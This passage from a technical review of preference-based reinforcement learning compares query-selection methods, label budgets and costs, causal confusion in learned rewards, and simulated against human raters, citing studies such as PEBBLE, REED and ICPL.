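That is about 55 correct answers and 8 wrong ones per 100 queries for CLARIFY, compared with 36 correct and 18 wrong for disagreement. The small gain in answerable queries could be chance, since the figures varied by 6 to 9 points between runs. The gains in accuracy and true reward are harder to explain by variation between runs, but three runs with expert raters are weak evidence of how contractors would do. There was again no comparison with random queries. Both policies also scored well below the 830 that the same learning algorithm reached with the true reward.

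Asking only about the pairs that are easiest to tell apart can make the robot less successful. When Mu and colleagues restricted a simulated rater's queries to pairs at the most clearly distinguishable distances, success fell from 78 to 61 percent at turning a dial and from 68 to 49 percent at sweeping. They suspect the chosen queries were too similar to one another.

*SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler test for which clips are easy to compare. The program first keeps the 30 percent of candidate pairs in which a robot arm's hand moves around most. It then finds the main line of movement in each clip and selects pairs whose lines lie at different angles. A line has no front or back, so this calculation alone can't distinguish a push from a pull, which is often the difference that matters.

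On six simulated arm tasks, the full method succeeded 97 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the method it builds on, which selects queries by disagreement. The full method also rewards the robot for visiting rarely seen places that resemble preferred clips, so query selection explains only part of the gain. Each part helped when Ni and colleagues tested it alone. They then ran policies trained in simulation on a physical UR5 arm, which opened a door in 85 percent of 20 attempts, compared with 55 percent for the next-best method. But a program made all the comparisons, so the claim that people find these clips easier to compare remains untested.

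### Clips that match what the robot does now

A query can be informative and easy to answer but useless to the robot at that moment. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that is trying to pick up blocks while its supervisor is asked about not harming people. The answer improves the learned reward overall, but the robot still doesn't know how to grasp a block.

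Hu and colleagues trained a simulated agent to cross a square to a goal, and plotted the clips that different selection rules chose. Random choice and disagreement-based selection both drew on all of the agent's past behaviour, and the clips they chose typically lay outside the area that the current policy visited. Hu and colleagues say this is why elaborate selection rules often barely beat random choice.

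The QPA method takes queries only from the most recent trajectories. In existing software, this can require only shortening the list of stored trajectories from which the program picks. QPA also trains the policy more often on recent experience, where the learned reward is based on fresh labels. On simulated walking and arm tasks, QPA learned faster than the methods it modified. Taking 20 or 50 percent of the queries from the robot's whole history, in case it contained better ones, reduced performance on the walking tasks.

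Ni and colleagues found less of an advantage for QPA. On their six arm tasks, it averaged 53 percent success, the same as PEBBLE, the older method that Hu and colleagues had used as a starting point. QPA was better than PEBBLE at locking a door and pressing a handle, but much worse at closing a window.

QPA picks at random among recent clips from a single policy, which are all alike. Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) argue in *PB²* that this can leave a robot stuck with a mediocre habit because raters never see an alternative. They train several policies at once. One maximises only the learned reward. The others also earn a bonus when a separate network can tell from the robot's situation which policy is in control, which pushes them to behave differently. A policy loses its bonus if its learned reward falls too far below that of the first, so it can't earn the bonus just by performing badly.

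Driss and colleagues also tried giving each policy its own reward network and no bonus. The policies behaved much alike, and the method did about as well as QPA. This is also a problem for disagreement selection, which relies on separately fitted networks to represent the different things a rater might want. If the networks are nearly identical, their agreement is not good evidence that they predict the rater's choice correctly. With simulated raters that made mistakes on similar clips, the varied policies did better than single-policy methods. Driss and colleagues did not test whether people find the resulting pairs easier to compare.

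### Early labels and later ones

The program needs some labels before the robot can learn anything, but the first clips show an untrained policy making random movements. In the study by Metcalf and colleagues, people hardly agreed on such clips. One remedy, used in PEBBLE and in the method of Ni and colleagues, is to let the robot practise first without labels, with a reward for reaching varied situations, so that the first clips show some recognisable behaviour.

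After the first batch of labels from the untrained policy, Christiano and colleagues collected the rest of their robot labels at a falling rate, proportional to

2 / (2 + T)

where T is the number of frames so far, in millions. Adding up the rate over time shows that the first 2 million frames get as many of these later labels as the next 4 million, and as many as the 8 million after that. This suits a policy that changes quickly at first and slowly later on.

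People don't follow such a schedule exactly. In the experiment with human raters, Hopper's progress was irregular because one contractor departed from the schedule. Labels given in a burst cover only what the robot is doing at that time. For Atari games, the program kept only the latest 3,000 labels so that a large stock of old ones wouldn't outweigh the new ones.

With a fixed set of recordings, the program can still choose which pairs to ask about, but it can't show raters what the new policy does. Learning algorithms for fixed recordings usually compensate by keeping the policy close to the recorded behaviour. This is safer, but it can make a bad learned reward look good. Mu and colleagues avoided D4RL, a popular collection of recordings, because policies trained on it can score well even when the reward is wrong.

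### When the robot exploits the learned reward

A robot that practises freely can move far from the behaviour that raters have seen, as happened with the endless Pong rallies in the test without fresh queries. More labels of the same kind would not necessarily have helped, as Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*.

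One experiment used 324 trajectories per task, recorded from a skilled policy with different amounts of random action mixed in. A simulated rater compared every pair, which gave 52,326 labels per task. The learned reward predicted the rater's choices on new pairs almost perfectly, but the policies trained on it performed poorly.

| Simulated task | Correct predictions on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
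|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

On the reaching task, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 45 points under that reward, while the much better policy trained on the true reward scored 3. The learning algorithm wasn't at fault, because it had found behaviour with a higher learned reward.

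In the feeding task, nearly all the recordings showed the spoon approaching the mouth from the front. If x is the spoon's distance in front of the mouth, and negative when the spoon is behind it, the correct reward is −|x|. A reward of −x ranks the positions in front of the mouth in the same order, with 10 worse than 5 and 5 worse than 0. The two rewards differ only behind the mouth, where there was almost no data. At x = −5, the correct reward is −5 and the mistaken one is +5, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

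This is causal confusion, in which the learned reward depends on something that was only correlated with good behaviour in the data. It can happen even when the rater makes no mistake, unlike the case of the hand that only seemed to grasp. On the reaching task, faster joint movement was slightly more common in high-reward moments, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin. Performance improved greatly when Tien and colleagues removed joint angles and speeds from the reward network's inputs. This didn't work for the feeding task, where the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the reward needs.

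*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) compares the problem to one in the video game CoinRun. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and agents learned to run right whether or not the coin was there. They had trained on the correct reward, so even a perfect reward function wouldn't rule out this kind of mistake.

Tien and colleagues tried several other remedies. A larger reward network matched the true reward more closely on the recorded behaviour, but less closely on the behaviour the robot then learned. They also subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever another network classified the robot's behaviour as unlike the recordings. The robot learned to exploit that network too, and performance got worse.

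Collecting new comparisons during training, as the Pong result suggests, didn't solve the problem here. In each of 50 rounds, Tien and colleagues recorded ten trajectories from the latest policy, had the simulated rater compare them with one another and with the old ones, and updated the reward and the policy. The reward's predictions stayed accurate, but the policies still performed poorly. The researchers call this test preliminary. It started from a reward that was already wrong, whereas Christiano and colleagues collected labels as the robot learned.

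The tasks may also explain the difference. Tien and colleagues ran the same experiment on Half-Cheetah, one of the robots from 2017, whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed. With 780 labels the learned reward was wrong, but with 7,140 it was roughly right. Scratching an itch depends on contact, force and movement since the last contact, and no amount of data they tried was enough. Success rose sharply only when they gave the reward network an extra input indicating whether the robot had just scratched the itch, which is most of what it was supposed to learn from the raters' comparisons.

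## How many comparisons are needed and what they cost

Query budgets for simulated robots range from 49 to 50,000 comparisons. Harder tasks need more labels, which explains part of the range. Some methods also have a lot of information about the task before the first query, and some queries show the rater far more than others.

Most of the low comparison counts come from methods designed to need fewer labels. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) lets the robot explore before anyone answers a query. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) starts from a reward network trained on other tasks. REED, the method in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2023), trains the reward network to predict the results of the robot's actions as well as the raters' choices. The raters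 are people in the first seven rows of the table and programs in the last four.

| Source | Simulated task | Queries | Who answered | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Eight robots | 700 | Contractors; a researcher for two tasks | 1.5-second clips | Usually slightly worse than simulated labels |
| Christiano and colleagues | Seven Atari games | 5,500 | Contractors | 1.7-second clips | Similar to simulated labels or slightly worse on most games |
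| Christiano and colleagues | Hopper backflip | 900 | Researchers | 1.5-second clips | Repeated backflips |
| Lee and colleagues | Hopper backflip | 50 | Researchers | 1-second clips | A backflip |
| Lee and colleagues | Four-legged robot waving a leg | 200 | Researchers | 1-second clips | Waves the chosen leg |
| Kim and colleagues (Preference Transformer) | Walking, mazes and arm tasks | 100 to 1,000 | Researchers | Clips from stored recordings | Large gain in mazes, little on arm tasks |
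| Cao and colleagues | Opening a window | 400 | Five volunteers | Two clips, with total rewards shown | Higher success than PEBBLE |
| Lee and colleagues | Walking and running | 1,400 | Simulated rater | Short clips | As good as training on the true reward |
| Hejna and Sadigh | Six arm tasks | A twentieth of PEBBLE's largest budgets | Simulated rater | Short clips | Nearly 100% success on almost all tasks |
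| Metcalf and colleagues | Walking and running | 50 | Simulated rater | 50-step clips | About 65% of the score from the true reward |
| Yu and colleagues (ICPL) | Nine robot tasks | 49 | Simulated rater | Finished policies | Better than older methods with 15,000 queries on seven tasks, equal on two |

A budget is the number of labels researchers allow, which may differ greatly from the number a task needs. For one simulated task, pressing a button with a robot arm, Cao and colleagues reused budgets of 100 and 2,000 queries from two earlier methods, while Metcalf and colleagues tested budgets of up to 20,000. The two backflips are also hard to compare because each team judged its own robot by eye. The budget fell from 900 queries to 50, but nobody knows whether the flips were equally good.

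### Time and money

At 3 to 5 seconds per query, 700 answers take between 35 and 58 minutes. For the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels take about five hours and would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, or 0.7 cents per label. The computing for one game took a day on a rented machine with one graphics card and cost about $25. Because this was nearly as much as the labelling cost, they concluded that reducing the number of labels further was already bringing diminishing returns.

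That conclusion depends on cheap, quick answers. At the $15 an hour that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aimed to pay, 5,000 labels cost $75 if they take five hours of labelling. If each label takes 12 seconds, as with the eight-second videos of Lyu and colleagues, the cost rises to $250. Some simulated arm tasks have needed 50,000 queries, which would take a person 56 hours at 4 seconds each and cost over $800. Asking 50 people to judge every pair, as one crowd study did, would multiply any of these costs by 50.

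Buying 700 labels for the simulated robots of 2017 would have cost about $5, so money is a weak reason to use fewer labels on tasks like these. A better reason is that someone who wants to teach a robot a personal preference can't hand the work to contractors, and may not want to spend an evening on it.

### Exploring first and reusing experience

PEBBLE saves labels in two ways. The first is its practice period without labels, which spares raters the random movements of an untrained robot. For 10,000 steps, the robot earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations:

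exploration reward = log(distance from s to its k-th nearest neighbour)

Here s is the robot's current situation, and its neighbours are the situations already in the robot's memory. The reward is high when s is far from all of them.

The second saving comes from reusing old experience. Christiano and colleagues chose learning algorithms that train on fresh experience and then discard it, which means they need a lot of practice. PEBBLE's algorithm stores every step and trains on it many times. The stored rewards go out of date whenever PEBBLE refits the learned reward, so it recalculates all of them. If the old version gave a stumble a reward of 2 and the new one gives it −1, PEBBLE replaces the 2 with −1 before the policy trains on that step again.

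With 1,400 answers from a simulated rater, PEBBLE performed as well on three walking and running tasks as the same algorithm trained on the true reward. Lee and colleagues also rebuilt the 2017 method with a newer learning algorithm. Even with up to 2,100 answers, it performed worse than that algorithm trained on the true reward. On the four-legged robot, recalculating the stored rewards helped a lot, and exploring first helped further.

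### Guessed labels and learned movement

SURF, a method by Park and colleagues that builds on PEBBLE, adds labels that no rater gave. As Yu and colleagues describe it, the program uses the current learned reward to predict the rater's answers for extra pairs of clips, then trains on the sufficiently confident predictions as if a rater had given them. These predictions contain no new information about what the rater wants, and the program also trains on any that are confident but wrong.

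REED gets its extra data from the robot's own movements. One network turns each situation and action into a list of numbers, and another uses that list to predict the next situation, also encoded as numbers. This needs no labels, so the program can train on every step the robot has taken. The learned reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the first network's list. Two actions that lead to similar outcomes should have similar lists, so a label about one also affects the reward for the other.

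Metcalf and colleagues used a simulated rater that made no mistakes to compare the methods. A score of 1 in the table means the policy earned as much true reward, averaged over all of training, as one trained on the true reward. The two REED scores are for different ways of training the prediction.

| Simulated robot | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | REED, two versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 50 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.66 and 0.62 |
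| Two-legged walker | 500 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.86 and 0.90 |
| Four-legged walker | 50 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.65 and 0.31 |
| Four-legged walker | 500 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 1.10 and 1.10 |
| Half-Cheetah | 50 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.63 and 0.70 |
| Half-Cheetah | 500 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.88 and 0.94 |

The researchers say that REED does as well with 50 labels as existing methods do with 500. Compared with PEBBLE, their average scores support this only for one version of REED on the four-legged walker. On the other two robots, REED with 50 labels scored below PEBBLE with 500, though scores varied so much between runs that the gap on the two-legged walker may be due to chance. REED's advantage over PEBBLE is much clearer when both use 50 labels.

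The savings were smaller on arm tasks, where different situations look much alike. One version of REED often failed completely on these tasks because it learned to encode every situation in nearly the same way. The other version scored 0.49 at pressing a button with 2,500 labels, while PEBBLE scored 0.66 with 10,000, so it didn't make up for having a quarter as many labels.

Guessed labels appear to be an unreliable substitute for real ones. SURF, which uses them, improved on PEBBLE for all three robots with 50 labels but did much worse on Half-Cheetah with 500. Yu and colleagues tested SURF without its technique for varying the training clips, and it scored 0.9 on a simulated Ant with 49 labels, compared with 6.0 for PEBBLE.

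### Earlier tasks

Opening a window and opening a drawer both involve reaching for a handle and moving it, so a reward network that has learned one should need fewer labels for the other. Hejna and Sadigh trained a network on comparisons from ten arm tasks to find weights ψ that are a good starting point for a new one. They looked for the weights that minimise

sum over earlier tasks of L(ψ − α∇L(ψ))

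where L is the usual loss on a task's labels and α is the size of a training step. The expression in brackets is the network after one step of training on that task. The method therefore doesn't look for a network that already does well on the ten tasks, but for one that does well after a little training on any of them.

On a new task, the program resets to these starting weights whenever new labels arrive and retrains on all the labels so far. This worked better than continuing from the latest weights. With a simulated rater and a twentieth of PEBBLE's largest budgets, the method reached a success rate near 100 percent on almost all of six new tasks. Hejna and Sadigh also trained policies from human users' answers and demonstrated the method on a physical Franka arm, but the twentyfold saving was measured with the simulated rater.

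That figure also excludes the labels for the ten earlier tasks. A program generated them from rewards that engineers had already written, so they added no labelling work to the experiment. Someone without those rewards would need another source of labels, and the method would save effort overall only if it were used for many new tasks.

### A rough reward to start from

An engineer who can't write a good reward can often write a poor one, such as a reward for keeping the hand near the object. Cao and colleagues keep this rough reward r⁰ and use labels only to learn a correction r′:

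r̂ = r⁰ + r′

The program puts the rough reward r⁰ on a standard scale and keeps the correction r′ between −1 and 1. The correction network also receives r⁰ as an input, so it can learn to reverse a rough reward that favours the wrong behaviour. With a deliberately reversed reward, the robot still learned to press a button in every test. Training on a rough reward alone never gave more than 60 percent success.

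The usual schedule for these arm tasks is 50 queries every 5,000 steps, or 5,000 queries over half a million steps. When Cao and colleagues cut this to 500 queries from a simulated rater, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60 percent. Their method stayed at 85 percent or more with a rough reward written by a person or a language model, but struggled with one learned from demonstrations. In the study with five volunteers, who gave 20 answers every 10,000 steps, their method learned to open a window faster and more reliably than PEBBLE with the same 400 queries. This is one of the few results on saving labels that come from people outside the research team.

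The researchers also ran policies on a physical Franka arm after training them in simulation with simulated labels. After 600,000 training steps, their method succeeded in 85 percent of attempts to pick up an object and carry it to a target, while PEBBLE never succeeded. Both methods received 50 labels every 5,000 steps, or 6,000 in total. The rough reward helped their method learn much more from the same number of labels, but a person would still have needed nearly seven hours to provide them at 4 seconds each.

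Using fewer comparisons may also leave less room for mistakes, and most of these reductions were achieved with simulated raters that never make any. Cao and colleagues tested MRN, another method that reduces the number of labels needed, on a button-pressing task. When the simulated rater answered wrongly 10 percent of the time, MRN succeeded in 16 percent of attempts. Adding a rough hand-written reward raised the success rate to 99 percent, but it fell to 46 percent when 15 percent of the answers were wrong. Lyu and colleagues' volunteers had an estimated error rate of about 12 percent on the ordinary display, which is within the range where these methods start to fail.

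The savings from different methods also don't necessarily multiply. Metcalf and colleagues point out that REED can be combined with methods such as SURF, but combining a tenfold saving over PEBBLE with a twentyfold one may not produce a two-hundredfold saving. The methods partly supply the same missing knowledge, for example that the hand must first reach the object.

### ICPL: 49 comparisons of finished policies

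ICPL, the method of Yu and colleagues, doesn't fit a reward network at all. A language model writes the reward as a short computer program and revises it after each round of feedback:

1. The language model receives a description of the task and the simulator's code, which names quantities such as the robot's speed. It writes six reward programs, and replaces any that won't run.
2. Reinforcement learning trains a separate policy on each of the six programs, and the computer makes a video of each result.
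3. A rater picks the best video and then the worst.
4. The language model receives the two corresponding reward programs and a record of how each part of the reward changed during training. It also gets a description of how the best program has changed from round to round. It then writes six new programs.

After five rounds, the rater chooses the best of the five round winners. In one trial, a simulated humanoid had to run fast. The first round's best program gave speed half the total weight and split the rest between smooth movement and staying near a target speed. Later rounds gave speed more weight and added a reward for staying upright, and the robot's score rose from 5.8 to 8.2.

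To compare this with other methods, Yu and colleagues converted the rater's choices into pairwise comparisons. Finding the best of K videos takes K − 1 comparisons, and finding the worst of the rest takes K − 2. Over N rounds, plus N − 1 comparisons for the final choice, the total is

N × [(K − 1) + (K − 2)] + (N − 1) = 2N(K − 1) − 1

With six videos and five rounds, this is 2 × 5 × 5 − 1 = 49 comparisons. The conversion is slightly unfair to ICPL because choosing a best and a worst from six videos has 30 possible outcomes, so it provides at most 4.9 bits of information, whereas nine separate comparisons could provide up to 9.

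In the main experiments, a program chose the videos using the task's true score. The table shows the seven harder tasks, and higher scores are better. On the other two, balancing a pole and balancing a ball, every method got the top score. "No feedback" means the language model wrote 30 programs without information about which ones worked.

| Simulated task | PEBBLE, 49 queries | PEBBLE, 15,000 queries | No feedback | ICPL, 49 queries |
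|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | −1.19 | −0.23 | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| Anymal robot dog | −1.34 | −0.73 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Ant | 5.99 | 8.54 | 9.35 | 12.04 |
| Humanoid | 3.67 | 6.16 | 8.31 | 9.23 |
| Opening a cabinet | 0.05 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shadow hand | 0.26 | 0.25 | 9.48 | 13.23 |
| Allegro hand | 0.15 | 0.28 | 23.88 | 25.03 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that ICPL reduces human effort at least 30 times. This matches the ratio between its 49 queries and the 1,500 that older methods used in another test without matching its performance. But a version of ICPL without feedback also beat PEBBLE on all seven tasks, even though PEBBLE used 15,000 queries. Most of ICPL's lead therefore comes from giving a language model the simulator's code rather than from better use of the rater's answers. The language model also received a task description indicating that a runner should be fast,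 which PEBBLE had to infer from labels alone.

The Shadow hand results show why the ratio means little. PEBBLE scored about the same with 49 queries as with 15,000, so a lack of labels wasn't limiting its score. If no number of labels would let a method succeed, the ratio is undefined because there is no label count to divide by 49.

Feedback helped, especially on Ant and the Shadow hand, where it raised the score by 29 and 40 percent. In practice, the version without feedback would also need a rater to find the best of its 30 policies. That takes 29 comparisons, so ICPL's feedback requires only 20 more.

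The scoring also favours ICPL. Yu and colleagues ran each method five times and reported the highest score. An ICPL run trains 30 policies, so its reported score is the best of 150 policies, compared with the best of five for PEBBLE.

### When a count of queries misleads

A query in ICPL compares two finished policies, each produced by a full training run, while a query in PEBBLE normally compares two short clips, often of a robot that can barely move. Each counts as one query, but a finished policy reveals much more about the reward behind it and takes far more computing to produce.

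For the humanoid, an ICPL run took 16.4 hours of training, and PEBBLE with 1,500 queries took 16.6 hours. The rebuilt 2017 method took 2.2 hours with 1,500 queries but learned much less. Each ICPL trial with volunteers took two to three days, including the waits between rounds. Comparing 1,500 pairs of short clips takes 100 minutes at 4 seconds per comparison. ICPL probably needs less of the rater's attention, but someone who wants the robot working the same day might prefer to answer the 1,500 queries.

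Lee and colleagues used 50 to 200 queries in PEBBLE's human experiments and report that these took at most an hour. Christiano and colleagues gave the same limit for the 900 queries they used to train a backflip. The PEBBLE experiments may have been much quicker, but the published limits don't show whether they were.

Measured time is a better basis for comparison, particularly when the types of query differ. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) plotted their results against time in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*. They first trained a "world model" of a simulated car race, a network that imitates the race well enough for a person to drive in it, and took all their clips from this model. The rater labelled single moments as good, neutral or unsafe in some versions, and compared two 20-step clips in others.

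The table shows what one person needed to produce the best policy with each method. Answering time is the average time per query multiplied by the number of queries.

| Feedback | Queries | Seconds per query | Answering time | Other time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single moments, clips made by a program | 3,675 | 1.7 | 102 min | 242 min waiting |
| Single moments, clips from a person's driving | 2,205 | 1.7 | 61 min | 5 min driving |
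| Comparisons | 500 | 7.1 | 59 min | 5 min driving |
| Comparisons with ties | 500 | 7.4 | 62 min | 5 min driving |
| Comparisons with ties and safety questions | 500 | 7.9 | 66 min | 5 min driving |

Comparisons required less than a quarter as many queries as labels for single moments from the same driving, but the two methods took almost the same amount of time. Beyond about 20 minutes of feedback, comparisons led to considerably better driving than labels did for the same time.

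The largest difference in the table is in the time spent waiting for clips, rather than answering. In the first method, a program searches for informative clips, and each one took over three minutes to make, so the rater spent four hours waiting for 75 clips. Letting a person drive around in the world model for five minutes replaced the search and gave slightly better policies, although that improvement could be chance (p = 0.06).

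The last row shows that some answers also contain more information than others. Raters first said whether each clip was safe, then which they preferred. If only one clip was safe, the program trained on a certain preference for that clip. If both were safe, it treated the rater's choice as only 75 percent certain. Each query took half a second longer than comparisons with ties. After this training, the car drove onto the grass significantly less often, but it also covered less of the track.

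These timings come mainly from one person on one task, and the spread in time per query was almost as large as the average. A second person's averages were similar, at 6.4 to 8.1 seconds. When both labelled the same 600 queries, they both skipped 172, partly because the world model had generated impossible scenes. A count of usable labels leaves out the time people spend on queries they skip.

Even measured feedback time leaves out some human work. The researchers drove 600 races by hand to train the world model, but they treat such recordings as already available. If each race took half a minute, as the drives inside the world model did, the driving adds five hours to the hour spent answering queries.

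## Simulated raters and AI models in place of people

Most reported reductions in the number of labels needed come from experiments in which a program compared the clips instead of a person. The program added up the true reward in each clip and chose the one with the higher total. More recently, researchers have also used AI models that watch the videos and choose between them. Results from either substitute apply to people only if people would have given similar answers, or at least answers that train the robot equally well.

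### Why a program usually answers

Comparing four methods on six tasks, with ten training runs for each combination and 1,000 labels per run, takes 240,000 labels, or about 267 hours of a person's time at 4 seconds per label. A simulated rater answers immediately and costs almost nothing. It also applies the same standard in every run, so one method can't look better just because it had a more careful rater.

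Metcalf and colleagues point out that researchers who collect human labels usually do so only for their new method. Their results show that the new method can work with people, but the evidence that it beats older methods still comes from simulated raters.

Unlike a person, a simulated rater reads the simulator's exact numbers, so a hand that blocks the camera doesn't affect its judgement, and it can distinguish a total reward of 100.01 from one of 100. It usually judges by partial return, the sum of rewards within a clip, as the standard formula assumes, whereas people also consider what is likely to happen next. The researchers then grade the finished policy with the same true reward that produced the labels. The labels, the formula and the final test therefore agree by design, which they rarely would if a person had answered. This setup fairly tests whether a method can recover a reward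 that somebody has already written down, but not whether it can capture an unwritten preference.

### Simulated raters with built-in flaws

One response is to make the program less perfect. In *B-Pref* (2021), Lee, Smith, Dragan and colleagues created simulated raters with what Wan and colleagues call "controlled irrationalities", to test how well learning methods cope with them. Most of the raters start from a score for each clip:

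score = β × (sum over steps of γᵏ⁻ᵗ rₜ)

Here rₜ is the true reward at step t, k is the number of steps, and γ is at most 1. A γ below 1 gives early steps less weight, as if the rater mainly remembered the end of the clip. The logistic function turns the difference between two clips' scores into a choice probability, and β sets how consistent the rater is. With a very large β, the rater always picks the clip with the higher score.

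The table applies each rule to the same invented pair of clips. Clip A has rewards of 5, 0 and 0, and clip B has rewards of 0, 0 and 4. The thresholds and error rates are also invented.

| Rater | Rule | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Picks the higher total | A |
| Inconsistent | Follows the logistic curve, with β = 1 | A 73% of the time |
| Mistaken | Reverses the perfect answer 10% of the time | A 90% of the time |
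| Tie-giving | Calls a tie if the totals differ by less than 2 | Tie |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if both totals are below 6 | None |
| Short-sighted | Sets γ to 0.8, so A scores 3.2 and B scores 4 | B |

These flaws should affect the learned reward differently. The inconsistent rater's errors are exactly those the standard formula models. The mistaken rater is as likely to be wrong about an obvious pair as about a close one. The short-sighted rater is wrong in the same direction every time, so more labels can't correct the error.

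Tests by Cao and colleagues and by Mu and colleagues suggest that wrong answers do more harm than skipped ones, although the two teams used different learning methods and tasks. The raters in the table all base their answers on the true reward rather than on videos, so none of them makes mistakes like the illusion of the grasping hand.

### People and programs in the 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues ran their experiments with both human and simulated raters. On the eight simulated robots, 700 simulated labels were enough to nearly match training on the true reward. With 1,400, the policies did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward was easier to learn from. Human labels were between half as efficient as simulated labels and equally efficient, depending on the task, except on Ant, where human labels did better.

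On the Atari games, 5,500 human labels often did about as well as 3,300 simulated ones. The researchers suggest that contractors made mistakes, disagreed, or answered in bursts that covered too little of the game. The experiment can't separate these causes. Each human result also comes from a single run, so the ratio of human to simulated labels is very approximate.

The racing game Enduro was an exception. The player scores by passing other cars, which rarely happens when it drives at random, so it had little to learn from either the true reward or a simulated rater that copies it. Human raters tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, and the player trained on their comparisons did better than one trained on the true reward with the same learning algorithm. In both Enduro and Ant, people helped by departing usefully from the true reward. A simulated rater can't do this, so experiments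 with one can also underestimate what people would achieve.

### A large test with people

Metcalf and colleagues set out to check the perfect simulated rater against a crowd. They used one simulated two-legged robot and three tasks: standing, walking and running. For each task they trained a policy on human labels, another on simulated labels and a third on the true reward. The procedure was the same for all three tasks:

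1. The robot moved at random for 1,000 steps and then explored without labels for 9,000. It knew nothing about its task yet, so the first clips were the same for every task and both kinds of rater.
2. The program chose 200 pairs of clips, mostly ones on which its reward networks disagreed. Fifty people judged each pair, and the majority answer became the label.
3. The program updated the reward with 100 of the labelled pairs, and the policy trained for another 20,000 steps before the next round.
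4. After ten rounds, at step 190,000, the queries stopped. The policy trained on the final reward until step 500,000.

The 2,033 participants gave about 280,000 answers in total. In the table, a score of 1 means the policy earned as much true reward as the one trained on the true reward at the same stage. The first column of scores comes from a separate test, in which both raters labelled the same first batch of clips and each policy then trained for 20,000 steps. The other two columns are averages over the main runs.

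| Task | After one round: people / program | Up to the last round: people / program | After the last round: people / program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.59 / 0.60 | 0.61 / 0.96 |
| Walking | 0.87 / 0.69 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.80 / 0.91 |
| Running | 1.01 / 0.96 | 0.40 / 0.42 | 0.53 / 0.60 |

Human labels did better after one round and simulated labels did better after the last, with almost the same averages in between. The human labels' early lead is the weaker finding, because the researchers don't report how much those scores varied between runs. A high score at that stage also means little in absolute terms, since the policy trained on the true reward had only just started learning.

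The crowd's labels led to a similar result even though they often differed from the program's. In the first round, the labels matched for 71 percent of standing pairs, 75 percent of walking pairs and 58 percent of running pairs. Running had the lowest match rate but also the smallest difference in score. Some mismatches were mild, because the crowd called many pairs a tie and the program never did.

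### Agreement among raters

To measure how far the participants agreed with one another, Metcalf and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the probability that two randomly chosen people gave the same answer to a query, averaged over all queries. Pₑ is the probability that they would match by chance, given how common each answer is overall. Kappa is therefore the agreement the raters achieved beyond chance, as a fraction of the most they could have achieved beyond chance.

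Suppose 30 of 50 people choose the first clip, 10 the second, 8 a tie and 2 "cannot tell". The probability that two of them match is

(30×29 + 10×9 + 8×7 + 2×1) / (50×49) = 0.42

If the four answers make up 35, 35, 25 and 5 percent of all answers, then Pₑ is 0.31. Kappa would then be about 0.15 in a study where every query had a 0.42 probability of a match.

In the experiment, kappa rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. Assuming the same Pₑ of 0.31, two people would have agreed 38 percent of the time at the start and 62 percent at the end. The crowd's labels did better than the program's at the start but worse at the end, even though agreement had risen.

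This is partly because kappa measures agreement between individuals, while the robot learned from majority votes. If each person independently chooses the better of two answers 60 percent of the time, two people agree only 52 percent of the time, barely more than chance, but a majority of 50 people is right about 90 percent of the time. Most projects have one person answer each query, so their early labels would probably be much worse than this crowd's.

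Raters can also agree on a wrong label, because they may all misread a video in the same way or judge by a standard that differs from the true reward.

Metcalf and colleagues tested whether keeping only the clearest labels would help. They trained policies on the 100 first-round pairs with the highest agreement, the 100 with the lowest, or 100 chosen at random.

| Task | Highest agreement | Random | Lowest agreement |
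|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Walking | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| Running | 1.08 | 1.01 | 0.87 |

The lowest-agreement pairs were clearly the worst, but the highest-agreement pairs beat random ones only for running, and by less than the variation between runs. Pairs that everyone finds easy may be too similar to one another. Mu and colleagues suspected this when they asked only about the most distinguishable clips. The test is also fairly weak, because only 173 pairs had usable labels and the highest- and lowest-agreement groups therefore shared 27 of them.

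### Why the human labels fell behind

Metcalf and colleagues suggest that late clips are harder to judge because both robots are close to doing the task properly. Their data support this for walking, where the crowd's labels matched the program's less often in the last two rounds. But for standing, raters agreed with each other at a high rate by then, ties had become rarer, and the crowd's labels matched the program's slightly more often. Standing also has the largest gap, 0.61 compared with 0.96. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers took the rising agreement as a sign that choosing had become easier.

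A difference in standards fits the result on the standing task better. Raters may have agreed that a robot was standing well enough while the true reward still scored some postures higher than others. In the walking task, the raters' instructions allowed the robot to learn to run, so their standard could clearly differ from the benchmark's. If a similar difference explains the standing result, part of the gap reflects disagreement with the benchmark rather than poor judgement.

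The timing of the gap suggests another possible cause, since it opened after the queries had stopped, when both policies were training on fixed rewards and reaching situations that no label covered. A small flaw in the human-trained reward could then have grown into a large loss, and a few more rounds of queries might have corrected the flaw. The two policies had also produced different clips since the first round, so the human and simulated raters labelled different behaviour.

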